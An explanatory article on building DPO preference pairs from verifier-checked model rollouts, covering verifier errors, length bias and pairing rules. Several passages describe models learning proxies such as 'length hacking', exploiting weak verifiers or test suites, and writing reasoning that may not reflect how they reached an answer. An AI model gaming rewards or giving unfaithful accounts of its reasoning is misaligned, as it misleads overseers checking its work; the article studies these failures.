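# Building preference pairs from verified model answers, and the length bias of choosing the longest correct one

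## From sampled attempts to a training pair

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as better. Human annotators supplied the first such labels, but developers can do without them where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. They have the model attempt a problem several times, check each attempt with the program, and label an attempt that passed as better than one that failed. They commonly train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Often several attempts pass, so developers need a rule for choosing one. Choosing the longest may teach the model to write more without reasoning better, even though careful work on a hard problem tends to take space.

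### Attempts and checks

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token; at 1 it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities, and higher settings give unlikely tokens a better chance. So at any temperature above 0, the same prompt can produce different responses. Models that work through a problem usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, including the reasoning and the answer.

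Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, give an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells in all. The answer is 72. Here are five invented rollouts:

| Rollout | What the chain of thought does | Tokens | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
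| A | Halves 48 to get 24, adds | 25 | 72 | pass |
| B | The same, then subtracts to check the sum | 70 | 72 | pass |
| C | Restates the question twice, halves 48, doubts the result, halves 48 again, adds | 160 | 72 | pass |
| D | Halves 48 and stops | 18 | 24 | fail |
| E | Doubles 48 by mistake, adds | 30 | 144 | fail |

The marks in the last column come from a verifier, which Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, describes as a program that compares the final answer with the known correct one and assigns a score. Chaudhry's verifier, built for a counting task with whole-number answers, takes the last integer on a line marked as the answer. If it finds none, it tries a boxed expression, then any integer in the text. The result must match the correct answer exactly, and a rollout that reaches 4,352 tokens scores zero whatever it contains. Exact matching is too strict when the same number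 can be written in several ways, so Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a toolkit that accepts 1/2 for 0.5. Verifiers for other kinds of task run a test suite, execute the response in a software environment, or ask a second model to judge it. The pass rate is the share of a prompt's rollouts that pass, here three in five.

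A preference pair takes one passing rollout as the chosen response and one failing rollout as the rejected response. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface from images taken before and after, uses a typical procedure. It samples five responses per input at temperature 0.8 and discards any that break the required format or hit the length limit. It sorts the rest by whether the final verdict matches the audited label, then pairs at most two wrong responses per input with right ones for the same input. This produced 559 pairs from 880 training examples. A prompt yields no pair if all its rollouts pass or all of them fail. Lanchantin and colleagues skip such prompts, which made up roughly half of each batch in their mathematics data.

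### The DPO loss

The probability that a model gives to a whole response is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per token. DPO compares these sums under two models: the one in training, and a frozen copy called the reference model. For one pair the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

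$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is that probability under the reference model. The logarithms are natural. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets the positive constant $\beta$; Pang and colleagues used 0.1 on GSM8K. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected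 one's.

The DPO loss is derived from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older procedure that first fits a separate reward model to people's votes and then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses without drifting far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution to this second step, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard statistical model of votes, due to Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that one response beats another at $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. This gives the DPO loss, which needs no reward model and no sampling during training.

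In this example with invented numbers, A is the chosen response and D is the rejected one. The reference model gives A a log-probability of −12 and D a log-probability of −10, so it favours the wrong answer. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the model gives A −8 and D −13. With β at 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−8 + 12) = 0.4 and D's is 0.1 × (−13 + 10) = −0.3. The margin is now 0.7, $\sigma(0.7)$ is 0.668, and the loss has fallen to 0.403.

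Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The size of the push is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs that the implicit rewards put in the wrong order get the most correction. In the example, this weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.33 once the margin is 0.7. It would be 0.67 if the margin were −0.7. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

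Two features of the loss matter for everything that follows. It depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards, so the chosen response need not become more probable. If A had slipped to −13 and D had dropped to −18, the margin would again be 0.7 and the loss the same. Pang and colleagues saw this happen on GSM8K, where plain DPO made the chosen responses less probable even as the margin grew. The other feature is that the label covers the whole response. DPO has no separate term for the final answer, so the push on C would take in the restatements and the doubting along with the 72. (The sums are also not averages per token, and for that reason, as *SteadyThought* (2026) points out, large differences in length can affect the training.)

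### Why people build pairs this way

Human votes are expensive and slow. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about 500,000 dollars, delivered over about six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematical reasoning weeks ahead. Once a verifier exists, each label costs almost nothing. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that when code does the checking, "the label is free". Pang and colleagues got 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round of training from about 7,500 problems. It is also easy to get fresh pairs from the current model, which matters because Lambert reports that preference data works best when it comes from the model being trained or a closely related one.

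The label also has a clearer meaning than a vote. A verifier that matches answers labels a response by whether its answer is correct, regardless of length. A vote records which response somebody liked, and length can affect that in either direction. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that pass from preference data into models. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), however, gave an AI judge pairs of correct answers, one short and direct, the other long and full of changes of course. Under instructions modelled on those for human labellers, the judge strongly favoured the short ones.

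A verifier can also be used without building pairs. The simplest way is to discard the failures and do supervised fine-tuning on the rollouts that passed, which is often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Its weakness is that it doesn't train the model to make failures less likely. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, the rejected ones also became more probable, and ended up almost as probable as the chosen ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 65.2%, compared with 73.1% after one round of training on pairs. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pairs, because the 73.1% needed an extra loss term that directly rewards the chosen response's probability. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached only 61.8%.

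More recent results are more favorable to DPO. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models for machine-checkable formal reasoning, compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on shared datasets. At the 4-billion-parameter size, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. DPO solved another 25 that fine-tuning missed, and fine-tuning solved 8 that DPO missed. DPO's advantage was mostly that it solved the same problems more reliably.

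In online reinforcement learning, the current model generates new rollouts throughout training, and the verifier scores them for each update. DPO in its original form instead trains on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used online variant, samples a group of rollouts per prompt and compares each one's score with the group average, so failed rollouts affect the update as well as successful ones. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using the same prompts and verifier, and GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on test problems. The experiment covered one synthetic task and one small model, and it did not include DPO.

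Lanchantin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 47.4% on a set of 500 competition problems. DPO on pairs collected once, before training, raised the score to 53.7%. DPO reached 58.7% with fresh pairs at every step and 58.9% with fresh pairs every hundred steps, about the same as GRPO at 58.1%. On this evidence, the age of the rollouts matters more than whether the loss is computed over pairs or groups, and a developer who resamples occasionally loses little accuracy by staying with DPO.

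### What the verifier leaves open

GRPO scores every rollout in the group, but a preference pair has only one chosen response. In Natalia's case, three rollouts (A, B and C) pass the verifier, which doesn't rank them. Lanchantin and colleagues pick one at random from those that passed. *ChainPrune* (2026), which aims to cut redundant reasoning, picks the shortest, using a measure that combines tokens and steps. Its rejected responses include correct ones that are much longer, and in those pairs the label depends only on length.

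Length is an appealing selection criterion because it is easy to measure. *Select2Reason* (2025) selected the longest reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning, which avoided the expense of having experts or a judging model rate them. The same idea could easily extend to preference pairs, by always choosing the longest rollout that passed. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on research agents, instead ranks attempts by the correctness of the answer. It avoids rules about step counts or plan length because they "can introduce systematic biases", although it still requires the chosen attempt to contain coherent reasoning and explicit planning.

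Under the longest-correct rule, Natalia's problem might yield C (160 tokens) as the chosen answer and D (18 tokens) as the rejected one. The label comes from comparing their final answers, 72 and 24. Nobody checked whether the 135 tokens that C has over A improved the solution, and the table suggests they added very little. Training on the pair still favours those tokens, and if the chosen answer is longer in most pairs, length predicts the label about as well as correctness does.

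Length bias can arise even when no one chooses responses by length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) built pairs in which the chosen response had the higher share of accurate statements. Such responses tend to be shorter, because removing false statements shortens a text. Because of this length difference, DPO training made the model's answers much shorter. To counter this, the paper kept only pairs whose two responses were within about 10% of each other in length.

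Length bias is a problem for people overseeing a model, first because it means training has rewarded something they did not ask for. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists "length hacking" among the standard failures of preference training. It is mild and easier to measure than most, but it arises in the same way as worse failures, because the label is a proxy for what the trainers want and the model learns whatever correlates with the label. Extra tokens also take computing time, and a response that overruns its limit may never reach an answer. In Chaudhry's experiment, the GRPO models wrote longer reasoning than the fine-tuned ones, and on the hardest problems the cap cut off between 20% and 55% of their responses. Padding also gives a person or monitoring program more to read when checking the chain of thought to see how a model got its answer. Rollout C, for example,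 takes 160 tokens for a sum that rollout A does in 25.

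## What the correctness and consistency checks establish

Rollout C passed because its answer was 72. To decide whether a rollout passes, a verifier runs several checks in order. It checks that the rollout finished and has the required format, finds the final answer, and then either compares it with a stored correct answer (the reference answer) or runs the response against tests. Some developers add a consistency check. Any of these checks can pass a wrong rollout, which is a false positive, or fail a correct one, which is a false negative. A false positive can become the chosen response in a preference pair, while a false negative can become the rejected response, in which case DPO lowers the probability of a correct solution.

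### Format and truncation

Developers cap the length of rollouts to save computing time, and the sampling program cuts off any rollout that reaches the cap. A format check then looks for whatever the next step needs, such as a boxed answer. Any complete and well-formed response passes, whether or not it is correct. The errors that matter here are false negatives, where the check rejects correct work in the wrong format or good reasoning that was cut off.

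Length already affects which responses pass these checks. In *PAEC* (2026), which proposes a way of training reasoning models, a cap of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of the responses early in training. A response without an answer can't pass, however good its reasoning, so the cap selects against long responses before anyone compares answers. The share of responses cut off fell as the model learned to stay within the limit.

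A developer can count cut-off rollouts as failures or leave them out. Counting them as failures puts the longest rollouts among the candidates for the rejected response, which favours brevity. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared the two treatments in online reinforcement learning. Leaving cut-off rollouts out helped at short token limits, where penalising them mostly added noise. The benefit shrank at 16,000 tokens and nearly disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, counting them as failures worked better, and the model also wrote more concisely.

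### Finding and matching the answer

The choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a careful method. The program takes the answer that follows the reasoning, converts it to a standard form and accepts it if the text is identical to the reference answer. Otherwise it calls a library that tests whether the two expressions are mathematically equal. The developers also had to put the reference answer inside a box before parsing it, because parsing it without one could change the expression. A looser extractor produces false positives. Chaudhry's falls back on any integer in the text, so a rollout with no final answer could pass if the program happened to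 pick the right number.

Once the program has an answer, rule-based matching rarely accepts a wrong one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct. But the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. Rules can fail to match equivalent forms, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes, or 0.5π and 90°.

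Many failures have more trivial causes. *TinyV* (2025) lists a rejection of "f(x)=2x" where the reference answer had a space between the 2 and the x, and another over a missing plus sign in front of infinity. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, so every rejection was an error. Four common verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it should have handled.

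These errors affect preference pairs more than one would expect from the 86% figure. If nine of ten rollouts on a problem are correct and the verifier misses 14% of correct answers at random, it will on average mark 1.26 correct rollouts as wrong along with the one that is wrong, so more than half of the candidates for the rejected response are correct. With six correct rollouts out of ten, the share is about 17%. These calculations are idealised, but Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. The problem is reduced because the failures cluster. If the verifier can't parse the reference answer, every rollout on that prompt fails, and the prompt yields no pair.

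False positives do occur. One set of rules in the survey accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. A more common case is a lucky guess, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. For the reasoning model *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the developers therefore left out multiple-choice and true/false questions. For other questions, they had a model guess eight times without reasoning and removed the question if any guess was right.

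### Running tests

Test suites err mostly in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. A suite accepts any program that gives the expected output on its inputs, so a wrong program may pass if there are few inputs. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model with the original tests and examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extended tests would have rejected. About 48% were wrong, and the rest reflected faults in the suites.

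These errors also repeat, because a wrong program that passes weak tests will pass them every time and could be the chosen response in many rounds. Random errors tend to average out over many rollouts. The damage was slight in Zhang's experiment, though, where training on the extended tests gave a lead of only 0.2 percentage points on unseen problems after 400 steps. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at finding gaps in the tests.

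Tests can also reject correct programs, usually because a person or model wrote a bad test. *Kimi k1.5* used a model to write test generators for contest problems that came without tests, then checked the results against submissions already known to be correct. It generated 50 test cases for each problem and ran 10 of these submissions on them. It kept a test case if at least 7 of the 10 submissions gave matching results, and kept the problem if at least 9 of the 10 passed all the remaining test cases. Of 1,000 problems, about 614 did not need a custom checking program, and 323 entered the training set. This procedure guards well against tests that fail correct programs, but it doesn't measure how many incorrect programs the tests would catch, because it doesn't run any.

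### Judging models and length

A model can recognise equivalent answers that rules miss, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2). *Kimi k1.5* trained two models to compare a response with the reference answer, each on about 800,000 examples. One gave a single score and was right in about 84.4% of manual spot checks. The other, which was used in training, wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was right in 98.5%. These figures don't separate false positives from false negatives, and the difference matters a good deal for this kind of verifier.

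Judging models tend to accept too many wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judging model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judging models accept a response that is just a colon. Huang and colleagues called the judging model only when the rules rejected an answer, which raised average accuracy after training by 2.3 points over rules alone. But some verifiers they fine-tuned for the job were easier for the model in training to exploit, even though they were more accurate on a fixed set of responses.

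Rule-based matching uses only the extracted answer, so once a rollout has finished, its length makes no difference. A model that reads the whole response may be influenced by its length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Bias After Another* on five reward models, which score a response without a reference answer. For each GSM8K problem, they collected a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

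None of the five models did. The oldest did no better than chance at picking short correct solutions over incorrect ones, but often picked the correct ones when they were padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer a wrong answer once the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and appear to have overcorrected. The direction of the bias can depend on the material even for a single model, since one of these newer models still gave longer responses higher scores across a broad benchmark.

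A developer who uses a reward model to decide which rollouts pass, or to rank those that do, may therefore build a length gap into the pairs without choosing by length. The chosen responses may come out longer or shorter depending on the reward model, so the developer has to measure the gap. Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias by subtracting a "length direction" from the reward model's internal activations. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 GSM8K solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the bias had reduced accuracy only slightly there.

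### Agreement with other rollouts

"Consistency" can mean that a rollout's answer agrees with other rollouts' answers, that the reference answer agrees with independent solvers' answers, or that a rollout's reasoning agrees with its own answer. These checks establish different things, and a rollout that does well on one can fail another.

Comparing rollouts with each other needs no reference answer. Correct solutions should agree with each other more often than mistaken ones do, so the most common answer is probably right. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled several rollouts per problem and counted the votes for each answer. They took a rollout with the most common answer as the chosen response and one with the least common answer as the rejected response, then weighted each pair by the difference in votes divided by the number of rollouts.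 In Natalia's case, 72 has three votes and 24 has one, so a pair of A and D would get a weight of (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. They picked at random among rollouts that shared the winning answer, so the rule does not favour C over A.

On GSM8K this worked almost as well as having the reference answers. After two rounds of training the model scored 63.9%, compared with 64.3% for pairs built from reference answers. On the harder MATH problems, where the model started at 14.5%, the result depended on how many votes the winning answer needed:

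| Votes required | Accuracy of chosen minus rejected responses | Pairs | Test accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

A stricter threshold gives cleaner labels but discards most of the problems, leaving only those on which the model already answers consistently.

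Majority voting fails when a model's most likely answer is wrong, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that more samples then only make the wrong majority firmer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority was wrong on about 26% of one set of competition problems and 73% of a harder set. The few rollouts with the right answer to such a problem may become the rejected responses. Further rounds can entrench the error, since training on votes makes a model more consistent whether or not its answers are right. In one reinforcement-learning run in the survey, the accuracy of majority-vote rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

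### Agreement on the reference answer

An exact match is little evidence that an answer is correct if the reference answer is wrong, which happens fairly often. Gupta and Joshi report error rates of 11% for the solutions in one well-known programming benchmark and about 20% for the labels in a mathematics dataset.

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, used other models to clean their mathematics labels before training a 32-billion-parameter model on preference pairs. They used a language model to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones, and removed proofs and questions with missing information. Then they sampled four more rounds of answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and dropped every problem with a pass rate of 0 or 1. For each remaining problem, they compared DeepSeek-R1's most common answer with the reference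 answer. If the two differed, they used OpenAI's o4-mini to solve the problem. If o4-mini's answer matched either of the other two, they took it as the reference answer. If all three answers differed, they discarded the problem.

A new reference answer can change which rollouts pass, so the developers then dropped any problem whose pass rate had become 0 or 1. The first round of dropping had already left only problems with both passing and failing rollouts for the comparison. If a reference answer is wrong and DeepSeek-R1 always gets the problem right, the pass rate is 0, and that first round removes the problem before anyone can correct its reference answer.

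At least two of the three sources agree on each reference answer that remains. This is better than an unchecked label, but two kinds of error still get through. If DeepSeek-R1's most common answer matches a wrong reference answer, the error isn't rechecked. If DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini make the same mistake, their answer replaces a correct label. How likely that is depends on how independent the models are. In one study of judging models in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading models made such similar errors that their combined votes were only as informative as about two independent votes.

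### Agreement between the reasoning and the answer

Neither a vote nor a better reference answer tests how a rollout reached its answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a solution that passes an answer match even though it sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then states the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

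Cases this bad may be uncommon. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains of thought that contained an error but ended in the correct answer. In eight, the model made the error in an exploratory branch or repaired it. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips that did not affect the requested conclusion. Only two undermined the argument. A reader could not have spotted any of these errors from the final answer.

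The usual check is to have a judging model read the reasoning step by step, and the result depends heavily on the model's instructions. The prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tells the judge to mark a solution as flawed if any step before a correct answer is invalid or unsupported. The one in *Curing Miracle Steps* tells it to excuse errors that the solution corrects itself, such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2". The strict rule probably penalizes long rollouts, because they contain more steps that can go wrong. Results from *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, are consistent with this. An arithmetic check flagged slips in between 0.6% and 14.3% of each model's correct answers, and the rate depended partly on how much arithmetic the model wrote out.

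*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check part of the reasoning. A language model translates the chain of thought into a small formal language in which every step lists the earlier claims it relies on. The program then recomputes the arithmetic, looks for steps that rely on claims not yet established, and tests whether the conclusion meets the problem's conditions. A language model judges only the steps that no program can compute. The translation is the weak point, because a model that has seen the reasoning may leave out a condition that the reasoning broke. A model therefore first extracts the conditions from the problem alone.

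In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a check into the selection of DPO pairs for an agent that operates a phone. The agent summarises the screen, plans a subtask and decides on an action before issuing the command. For each of these three stages, separately trained models estimate how likely the correct command is with and without that stage's text. The stage's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, so a stage that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 gains log 2, or about 0.69. The chosen response must produce the labelled action and have a positive gain at every stage. Checking each stage can reject responses that a check on the total gain would accept. The three gains add up to the log-ratio between the final probability and the initial one, so a misleading summary followed by a very good plan could have the same total as two helpful stages. A positive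 gain means only that the text made the correct command easier to predict, which a false description of the screen could also do.

### What a pass does not show

If a response passes an answer match, the program found an answer in it equivalent to the reference answer. This is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, though it is stronger when the answer is hard to guess. Checks on the reasoning add to that evidence, but they can also miss errors. In *EngTrace*, a response that misstates the rule it applies and then computes the right answer passes every deterministic check, and only a reader can catch the error.

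None of these checks measures whether the reasoning was concise. Rollouts A and C both reach 72 by valid steps, so a verifier for sound reasoning could pass both. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of the field's common traps the belief that a long chain of thought means good reasoning. According to the primer, a chain of thought is useful when its steps are valid and relevant to the task and a reader can check them.

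Honesty is harder still to establish. A written explanation may leave out what led the model to its answer, or justify an answer it reached in some other way. A model that had memorised the answer to Natalia's problem could write out the same halving and adding as rollout A and pass every check described here.

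## Pairing correct attempts with incorrect ones

After the verifier marks each response correct or incorrect, a developer has to decide how many pairs to take from each problem and which responses to put in them. Pang and colleagues published a procedure for this in 2024, and most later work uses a variation of it.

### The basic procedure

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and the training problems in GSM8K. Each round of training went as follows:

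1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to each problem.
2. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer and split the solutions into a correct set and an incorrect set.
3. The program walked through both sets together, pairing the first correct solution with the first incorrect one, the second with the second, and so on until it had 10 pairs. When it reached the end of a set, it went back to that set's first entry.
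4. The model trained on the pairs from all the problems, with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference model. The result became the current model for the next round.

In Natalia's case, rollouts A, B and C are correct, and D and E are incorrect. The walk pairs A with D, B with E, C with D, A with E, B with D and C with E, then repeats the first four pairs. A is the chosen response four times and B and C three times each, so the rambling solution is chosen almost as often as the short one.

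Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct set so that it was never empty, and dropped problems with no incorrect solutions. Wrong answers became scarce as the model improved, so the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the third and fourth rounds. The shortage was worse on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

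Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. GSM8K is far too easy for current models, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing methods on the same starting model. For example, doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% from a second round with new rollouts. This fits the later finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that occasional resampling recovers most of the benefit of online training.

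Three rounds also raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge. The ARC-Challenge gain is a little surprising, because lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice questions. The method evidently works even when a fair number of the chosen responses are lucky guesses.

### The likelihood term

The loss in step 4 is not plain DPO. Pang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable:

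$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term. They tried values from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. The new term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss averaged over tokens, whereas the DPO part sums over them.

In the earlier GSM8K comparison, the model scored 73.1% with this term and 61.8% without it. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and then running plain DPO did no better, at 60.3%, so fine-tuning beforehand doesn't replace using the term during preference training. On MATH, plain DPO left accuracy unchanged at 12.4%, while one round with the term raised it to 17.7%.

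In the earlier example with rollouts A and D, the DPO loss was 0.403 both when A's log-probability rose to −8 and D's fell to −13, and when A's fell to −13 and D's to −18. A has 25 tokens, so the likelihood term is 8/25, or 0.32, in the first case and 13/25, or 0.52, in the second. The total loss is 0.723 when A becomes more probable and 0.923 when it becomes less probable, so training now favours the first outcome.

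Chosen responses often lose probability during training, which the loss permits but doesn't explain. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers that reported it. One possible cause is that correct and incorrect solutions to a problem share a lot of wording, so making a failed rollout less probable can do the same to a successful one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found some support for this. A DPO update on a single pair worked as intended and also made similar responses more probable. In training on many pairs, updates from one pair affected related responses in others, which could lower the probability of chosen responses.

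*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) explains this differently: the implicit reward does not account for total probability. A model's probabilities over all possible responses must add up to one, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, it goes to responses that no verifier has marked. The paper adds a term that conserves the pair's combined probability. The two explanations are compatible, and neither is settled.

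Displacement can also take a while to appear. *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, found that under plain DPO the implicit reward of the chosen responses first rose and then fell. In one comparison it fell markedly after step 1,000, a decline that a developer watching only the margin would miss.

It's less clear how much of the accuracy loss comes from displacement. Plain DPO improved on the starting model on GSM8K despite the displacement. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, the probability of the correct responses barely rose under plain DPO, and the likelihood term helped there too. Pang and colleagues also leave open whether the term is needed when the responses come from other models. Their pairs came from the model in training, so both responses started with a fairly high probability.

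### Equal numbers from both sets

Under the basic procedure, a problem with one incorrect solution and 29 correct ones still gives ten pairs, all with the same rejected response. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *HS-STAR* by using each response at most once. They ranked the correct and incorrect solutions separately by score and paired the top $k$ of one set with the top $k$ of the other, where $k$ is the size of the smaller set. With eight rollouts, a problem with seven correct solutions gives one pair, and a problem with four correct solutions gives four.

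A process reward model scored each step of a solution, and the solution's score was that of its worst step. This favours correct solutions with sound reasoning, and it favours incorrect solutions in which every step looks plausible over those that went obviously wrong. Natalia's problem would give two pairs, and the step scores would determine which of A, B and C to leave out.

The rule also gives more weight to problems that the model gets right about half the time, and Xiong and colleagues had evidence that these are the useful ones. In a pilot experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, they measured each problem's pass rate over 100 rollouts. Training only on problems with pass rates between 12.5% and 87.5% gave results 0.2 points better than training on all of them. Training only on the easier or only on the harder problems gave much worse results.

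Sampling a hundred rollouts per problem takes too much compute for routine use, so HS-STaR draws three, estimates the difficulty from the answers and the step scores, and uses the remaining rollouts on problems of medium difficulty. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, it beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.2 points on three models. The alternatives included ordinary DPO with the same number of rollouts. Because HS-STaR changes both the sampling and the pairing, these results don't show how much the pairing rule contributed. The pilot suggests that much of the gain came from the sampling.

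### Highest score against lowest

When a judge or reward model scores each response, the obvious rule is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example, in which the model generated four responses to each prompt and a judging model scored them for helpfulness or safety. The judge was instructed not to penalise differences in reasoning length.

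This rule works with a handful of responses per prompt but not with hundreds. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number from 5 to 200 and found that the trained models did not improve steadily and some got worse. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general requests, with scores corrected for response length.

To find out which end of the score range caused the problem, they treated each prompt's scores as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They took the responses with scores closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. These seven positions make 21 possible pairs, and they trained each of four models separately on each pairing, giving 84 trained models.

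Rejected responses near μ − 2σ worked best. With the chosen response near μ + 2σ, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 48.2% of comparisons, about 3 points more than under the highest-against-lowest rule. Training on pairs with similar scores helped much less, and the model won only 34.6% when the rejected response was near μ + σ. Xiao and colleagues compared loss curves for six datasets, and the highest-against-lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss. The model could therefore tell these pairs apart easily, and the researchers suspect that it overfitted.

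Their practical rule is to use the best of all the responses as chosen and the worst of a random five as rejected. They call the worst of five a proxy for μ − 2σ, but it is a loose one, because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 200 averages about 2.7 below. The rule's main effect is probably to keep the very worst responses out of the pairs.

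None of this applies directly to verified reasoning, where the score is either pass or fail and there is no tail to avoid. To use it, a developer would have to add a second score, along with any biases that score has. The general caution may still hold, because a failed rollout that breaks off or repeats itself is easy to distinguish from a correct solution, and a model can learn to do so without learning any mathematics.

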